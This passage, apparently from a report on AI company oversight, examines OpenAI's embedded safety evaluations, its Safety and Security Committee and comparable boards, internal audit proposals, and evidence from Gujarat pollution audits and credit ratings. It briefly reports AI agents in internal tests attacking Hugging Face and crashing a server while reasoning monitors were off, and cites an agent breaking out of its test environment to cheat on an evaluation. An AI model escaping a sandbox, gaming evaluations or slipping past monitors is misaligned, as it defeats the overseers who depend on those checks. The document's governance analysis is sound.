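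Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also go directly to the committee. This gives an evaluator a way around an obstructive manager. But everyone who can settle the dispute belongs to OpenAI or to the nonprofit that controls it, so the arrangement depends on how independent the committee is.

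The protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an overseer and the company it oversees. A cooling-off period weakens the temptation to go easy on a future employer, provided it is long enough to make the job offer uncertain. But a rule about individual job moves wouldn't cover an evaluator's owners, who may think about selling the business to an AI company. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

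### Talking to employees, and publishing what they say

The terms for talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved.

If the engineer who knows about the ten days without monitoring isn't on the list, she can still contact Apollo, but OpenAI will learn about it before she can explain anything. An employee who has something damaging to say and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs would probably mind that, though one with a minor technical point might not.

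If she is on the list and tells Apollo, Apollo still can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and a report shouldn't present one engineer's recollection as a fact about the company. Formal confirmation also puts OpenAI on record, so a false statement would be more serious than a misleading remark in conversation. But readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something about its monitoring. They can't tell whether the engineer was wrong, OpenAI was protecting a secret, or it was hiding a failure. Apollo's best defence is to use the conversation as a lead and look for the missing alerts itself, which requires access to the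 monitoring records.

Apollo and Transluce have different publication terms. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose how any redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions, and will give the full version to the Safety and Security Committee.

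Transluce also accepted a restriction that partly defeats the purpose of working inside OpenAI. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The committee will learn what Transluce found about them but the public won't, even though the July attack came from models in internal testing.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before telling everyone else. Waiting makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less for a finding about the past, such as a failure to investigate an alert, where delay protects only the company's reputation. A fixed deadline would limit the damage in both cases. METR managed to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack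 about six weeks after the end of the period it studied.

### Is this what an employee can see?

By most accounts, the outside assessors at OpenAI do not have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

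Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That also seems true, since METR can examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which very few outsiders have ever been able to do.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since OpenAI emphasises how sensitive the material is and the critics emphasise how freely an assessor can move around. An assessor who has to request each item needs to know or guess that it exists, while an employee comes across things by accident, such as a colleague's complaint about a broken monitor or a worried thread about last week's experiment. Von Arx said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which a list of pre-approved documents can't do.

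"Employee-like" was a vague promise, because no large company lets every employee read everything. Slack also contains legal advice, personnel matters and business plans that a safety evaluator doesn't need. But OpenAI could have let assessors search the channels where its researchers discuss safety and training, which would have been much closer to what Altman promised.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations don't yet have any standards, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The practice is new, but GovAI and Apollo had both published detailed recommendations in September, and Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard.

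By early December, Apollo was complaining too, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It said OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the job to be limited to a single part of how it trained a single model. If so, Apollo could perhaps say something about whether that training encouraged subversion, but very little about whether models had attempted it during internal use. EconoTimes doesn't give OpenAI's response. OpenAI had planned Apollo's assessment in two stages, so access might widen later.

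### What OpenAI gave up

The table compares who held each point of control in the two arrangements.

| Point of control | Hugging Face investigation | November pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the scrutiny | OpenAI | OpenAI, after public promises |
| Choosing the overseer | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Setting the scope | OpenAI set the dates | Mostly OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
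| Granting access | OpenAI | OpenAI, but Transluce can publish refusals |
| Setting the timing | OpenAI, which extended the work twice | Agreed periods of four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Paying | No fee; free credits | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI pays for its computing |
| Approving publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
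| Acting on the result | OpenAI | OpenAI, though the board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
| Ending the relationship | OpenAI | No firm commitment to continue; OpenAI and Transluce intend a follow-up in early 2027 |

OpenAI's most important concession concerns publication. In 2025 it could withhold approval from an evaluator's text, and now it has to justify removing particular information. It has also let evaluators describe the limits on their own work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Evaluators can then tell the public when they were denied access, though this doesn't give them that access.

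OpenAI kept nearly all its control over whether the work happens, who does it and what happens afterwards. The pilots also fall well short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. An evaluator who hopes for a second, deeper pilot in 2027 has a reason to be agreeable during the first, just as METR had a reason to think about the next incident while writing about this one.

Another, less visible loss is that evaluators who learn a company's secrets can no longer speak freely about it, even on subjects where they know the answer and outsiders are guessing. The few people best qualified to contradict a company in public may all end up bound by its confidentiality rules. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue its fully public research. That seems wise, because someone has to be able to criticise OpenAI without being restricted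 by the agreement.

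## Can a safety board that the company created stop a release?

An evaluator working inside OpenAI can take unresolved disputes with the company's executives to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Unlike any evaluator, the committee can also halt a model's release. How useful that power is depends on whom the committee reports to.

The reporting line of any safety board consists of who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who gives them information, and whether their decision binds the company or the company can treat it as advice.

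A board with binding authority to stop a launch may never see a reason to use that authority if the chief executive picks its members and controls everything they read. An advisory board that chooses its own members and talks freely to engineers might achieve more, as long as somebody at the company listens to it.

The table gives short answers for the main bodies at three companies.

| Body | Who appoints and dismisses it | Who informs it | Does its decision bind? |
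|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's safety staff | No, leadership can reject its recommendations |
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board | Mainly the company, though some evaluators can go to it directly | Yes, on safety and security, under a contract that isn't public |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | Yes, jointly with the chief executive |
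| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees, though Anthropic chose the first ones | Mainly Anthropic | It has no vote on releases, but it elects directors |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google | Google's staff | They approve safety plans, but Google can change their role |

### Insiders who judge the company's models

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group to help leaders and directors with safety decisions, and gave it a fast track for emergencies. The group's members come from different parts of the company. The group evaluates how risky a model is and which safeguards it needs, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees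 those decisions.

A member who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to persuade the people who run the company. Internal advice normally works this way, and it has an advantage, because insiders know the models well and can object months before an outsider hears of them. If leadership overrules the group, the SSC can ask why, but only if somebody tells it about the disagreement.

The group's role looks smaller in OpenAI's newer policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer policy does not include this responsibility. Under the newer policy, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the group and from outside experts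 "as available and appropriate".

Anthropic gives a similar job to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before they go ahead. Staff can also report violations of the policy to the officer, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic has revised the policy since then.

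The officer Anthropic named in 2024 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The policy required his agreement, so he could block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do. But he also helps run the company and benefits when it does well, so he is more like a cautious executive than an overseer.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability, the company draws up a response plan for a council to review and approve. The council might be the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg; the Responsibility and Safety Council; or a Google-wide compliance council. A council that must approve a plan has more power than one that only comments on it, but its members work for Google, and Google wrote the rules that give them that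 power.

Google also set up a council of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It announced the council in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested about one of the members. Nothing prevented Google from closing the whole council to end the dispute.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to put some power outside management's control. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has to notify them before any action that could significantly alter the company. The trust chose Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025.

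Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a release itself. Trustees who thought a launch was reckless would have to convince the directors, who could then order the chief executive to wait, or replace him. Evaluators sometimes get a model only a week before launch, and the trustees may not hear of a problem much sooner. The trust is better suited to influencing who runs the company over several years than to stopping a particular release.

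The 2023 design also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe, which is sensible for an untested legal structure, but it gives shareholders the final decision over those powers. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 makes this provision matter more, because many of the new shareholders will have bought their shares purely as an investment. If the provision survived the listing, how secure the trust's powers are depends on how many votes those shareholders have and how large the majority must be.

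### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board. It began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, and Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could attract scrutiny. OpenAI's announcement shows that he was still a member when Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that August.

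Altman left the committee in September 2024. Kolter became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The company reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and promised them regular reports on the testing of future models and on monitoring after release.

The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions that Not For Private Gain sets out in detail.

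Under those conditions, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but can observe all the board's meetings. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

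On paper, the committee is in a strong position. It doesn't have to persuade the chief executive, and the company can't lawfully use the expense of a delay as a reason to refuse it.

OpenAI hasn't published the contract, the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, or its interpretation of "safety and security". The committee's authority clearly covers stopping a public launch, but the public doesn't know whether the committee must also approve a decision to run thousands of agents internally with little monitoring, which may be just as dangerous. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's rights would survive the stock-market listing that OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

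### Two formal delays

The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also held up models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that a safety board created by an AI company can slow a release, and Kolter gave it in court, where a false answer has consequences. It also shows that a board can delay a launch without a confrontation, by not starting its final review until it has the data.

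But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The testimony would fit a three-day delay to finish paperwork or a three-month delay that let a competitor get ahead. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, although the committee can require them. Since OpenAI agreed each time, nobody has seen what happens when the company badly wants to launch and the committee refuses. OpenAI may have agreed because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

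### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board.

It met this condition on September 9 by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He later advised CAISI, and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the restructuring, calls the appointment the bare minimum.

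OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen Christiano for reassuring views. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He also thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC publishes very little that would let anyone judge it that way.

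The two independent directors, Kolter and Christiano, are still a minority on the nonprofit's 11-member board. To reach a majority of six, they would need the votes of four of the nine directors who sit on both boards. On the committee, they would need only one more vote if the other members are still D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone, who were on it in 2024. But because the resolution is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the full board could overrule the committee or replace its members after an unwelcome decision.

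Serving on both boards isn't improper, and the rule about considering only the mission should in theory remove the conflict on safety questions. But a director who votes to halt a launch has to discuss the lost revenue at the company's next board meeting. The agreements require annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, which may help them recognise the conflict but doesn't remove it.

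Some directors also have business interests. According to *Not For Private Gain*, six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer, and according to the *Report Card* he holds equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties don't show that any director has made a bad decision about a model, but they give several of the people who could remove a member of the committee another reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

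### What the committee gets to hear

All SSC members are part-time directors. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the nonprofit oversee the company. The nonprofit's announced hires mostly work on its grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, even though the nonprofit's committee can stop a launch.

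The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends mostly on what the company tells it. The events before the attack on Hugging Face show why this matters. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

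Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. If managers decided not to tell the committee, they undermined it. It's also quite possible that the staff involved didn't realise how serious the problem was, and so didn't think to report it to the committee. A new member with better judgement would help only in the first case. The other two call for a rule about which incidents must go to the committee, and someone to check that they do.

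OpenAI has said that the SSC oversees its investigation of the incident. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents as of September. The article also describes the committee as having the final say on releases, including Astra, which OpenAI had launched the week before. The committee presumably accepted that launch, but it hasn't explained what it asked for beforehand.

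A dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team raises the same question of who informs the committee. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to OpenAI, separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Report Card* dates the team's end to just before the Hugging Face incident, but the Financial Times' report places it weeks afterwards.

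The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both describe senior staff who each handle one kind of danger, but they disagree about whether those staff are still a team. For the SSC, it matters more whether anyone below Jain still combines the evidence on all the dangers, because some problems involve more than one speciality. For example, an agent that breaks out of its test environment to cheat on an evaluation is a problem of both cybersecurity and control, and each leader could reasonably expect the other to report it.

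Researchers can also talk to directors informally. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they then wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They said Balesni had talked to board members and senior executives about his work on an agreement between AI companies, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

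The three are parties to the dispute, and their letter can't show how many of their former colleagues have become afraid to disagree openly. OpenAI's staff have sometimes spoken up, as when 394 of them signed a petition on the pace of AI development. But if even a few researchers stop telling directors about their worries, the committee will rely more on management's reports and probably won't notice the change.

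### OpenAI's answer and the missing report

OpenAI says its governance has become stronger. The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. It credits the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the arrangement and says the nonprofit benefits from directors who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano's appointment supports this, as do the company's decisions after the attack to pause part of its work on Astra and begin rewriting its safety rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring the company added requires about 20% extra computing. A company that cared only about speed wouldn't have accepted that. But it isn't clear whether the committee demanded any of these measures or management chose them itself.

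The agreements require the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the company could answer such questions there. Not For Private Gain found no report in September 2026 but expected the first one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. It recommends that the report cover when and how the committee has used its authority, how it learned of safety incidents, and what staff, money and technical access it has, with numbers that people can compare from year to year.

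None of this would require OpenAI to reveal how its models work. If the company said, for example, that the committee had delayed one model by five weeks because of a failed safeguard test, the public would learn far more than it did from Kolter's testimony, and competitors would gain little.

### When OpenAI's board removed the chief executive

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used the board's strongest power by dismissing Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The board controlled the business then too, and most of its directors had no financial stake in the company.

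The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but their decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

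OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for his successor. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company without the people who made it valuable. The directors also gave very little public explanation for the dismissal, so staff who might have sympathised with them had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

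Altman's dismissal wasn't the result of a dispute about releasing a particular model. According to OpenAI, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that it followed a breakdown in trust and didn't arise from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board was relying on inaccurate information about safety long before it voted to dismiss him.

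Dismissing a chief executive is so drastic that a board can hardly use it to correct a smaller mistake. The SSC's power to delay one model is more practical, because employees are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay. The committee has formally asked for two delays without any known revolt, which supports this. A longer halt to OpenAI's most profitable model would be much closer to the situation in 2023, and the directors would again need to convince the staff that they had a good reason.

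### Boards outside the company

Companies have also created boards that are legally separate from them. Meta's Oversight Board, which issued its first rulings in January 2021, reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid $130 million into an independent trust to fund the board and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take back money it has given to the trust, so it can't punish a ruling by cutting off members' pay the next month. But when the money runs out, the board needs Meta to contribute again.

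Meta picked the first co-chairs, who worked with Meta to choose the other early members. The trustees formally appoint members and can't remove them for how they decide cases. The board chooses its own cases from user appeals and questions that Meta refers to it. Its ruling on an individual post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. When the board recommends a wider change of policy, Meta has to respond but may refuse.

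In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's (now Meta's) suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but ruled that the company couldn't make it indefinite. Facebook responded with a two-year suspension. Although the board had its own money and binding powers, it couldn't force the company to tell it everything. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions about the case. Later that year, after press reports revealed how widely Facebook exempted prominent users from normal enforcement, the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about this programme.

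In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than all of the Oversight Board's rulings combined. The board later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily, but it had no power to stop them.

Meta can accept binding rulings from its Oversight Board partly because a single post matters little to its business. An AI company that gave a board the same power over single releases would risk far more, since one model can bring in much of its revenue. The company could more easily copy the way Meta's board is funded. A trust with several years of money would let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) hire staff who didn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The right to choose cases would also be useful if it let a safety board examine an internal model before management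 asked it to.

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to protect schools.

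Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Smith paused the project at about the same time. The board's vote had not stopped the project, but the resignations seem to have done so, because customers and journalists learned from them that the company's own experts thought the plan was bad. But the members could resign only once, and Axon then had to find new advisers, who knew that it had not followed the previous board's advice.

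Members of an AI company's safety board could resign too. Christiano's departure from the SSC would attract a lot of attention, particularly after his public warnings. The public learns much more from a resignation if the member can explain it. A company that wanted a credible board could therefore promise in advance to let members describe a safety dispute in general terms, as long as they kept technical secrets confidential.

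### An auditor who reports to the directors

A safety board that meets part-time can't check everything that managers tell it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose addressing this with internal auditors, who are standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company, but they report directly to its board and don't help run the activities they examine. They follow a plan approved by the board to check whether the company's controls work in practice.

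Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into three layers. The questions in the table are examples.

| Layer | Question for the auditor | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Quickly | High |
| System | Do the monitors cover every place where agents run? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Do serious warnings from staff reach the board? | Slowest | Low |

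Outside evaluators already do much of the checking of models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides similar checks on the other two layers. Those were the layers that failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Without knowing much about machine learning, an auditor could have compared a list of running evaluations with a list of monitored ones and found that the monitors were off. An auditor could also have traced the June 27 warning through the company and told the SSC where it stopped.

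The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each needs to see. This makes secrets easier to protect than if an outside firm did everything, and makes the audit more credible than if employees did it all.

An annual audit would be too slow for some questions. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. They suggest different schedules for different questions. A company might review its escalation rules once a year and check continuously that its monitors are running.

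One weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays their salaries. Reporting to the board helps only if the board also hires the chief auditor, sets their pay and decides when to dismiss them. If the chief executive makes those decisions, the auditor has much the same reason to be lenient as any other employee. Drawing on earlier work by Jonas Schuett, Gomez and colleagues warn that founders who dominate their companies could make this worse.

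The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can choose who does the checking.

OpenAI's chief auditor should report to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) rather than the company's own board, because the committee can halt a release and its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. The company already has to provide the nonprofit with staff at no cost, so OpenAI could set this up without changing its agreements with the attorneys general. The auditors could then read the internal messages and incident records that outside evaluators have struggled to get, and the committee could have them look for something without first asking management whether it exists.

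## What happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector?

Companies outside AI have chosen and paid their own inspectors for decades, which has let researchers measure how this affects what inspectors report. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate renewed every two years, no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

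*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They studied 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly double the usual price. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

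The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Backcheck readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
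| The lottery | 39% | 14% |

When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were over the limit, but the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lottery than at plants that chose and paid it. This weakens any defense of a company-run system that relies on the good character of its auditors.

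The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

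The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits would probably have done little to reduce air and water pollution if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant in the system got every part. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors also became more accurate at plants outside the new system after a backcheck there, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. But neither comparison came from the lottery, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

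Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. Auditors who get a higher fee without any checks can keep the money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. An auditor assigned at random still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it. An AI evaluator that refuses company money but still depends on the company's invitation has adopted only one part of the reform, so the Gujarat result doesn't show that the evaluator's reports will be more honest.

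The regulator made random assignment permanent in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price. The approved reform also included rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also use random selection. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs a pooled fund so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

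The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the people doing the backchecks started colluding with the auditors.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

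When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

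Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after the change, the agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Perhaps companies share more information with an agency they pay. The events of 1974 are therefore good evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate.

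The ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were much harder to defend. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 securities backed by home mortgages. In 2006 alone it gave this rating to 9,029, more than 30 every working day, according to the chair of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's batch. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that a Senate inquiry called inaccurate top ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis". The Commission also blamed the firms and investors who had relied on the agencies blindly.

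Many people who earned no fees from issuers also misjudged the housing market, so the crisis doesn't prove that the payment system caused the rating errors. Griffin and Tang, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, offer more direct evidence from inside one agency. The agency evidently had more accurate judgements available than those it sold, because the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

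Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, use company loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. A 2005 loan to Disney illustrates their method. If S&P cut Disney's rating from A+ to A, the interest rate stayed the same, but a cut from A to A− could cost Disney about $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its client's interests would be just as willing to make the second cut as the first.

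Rating agencies were more reluctant to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average chance. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. The effect held even after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their trouble.

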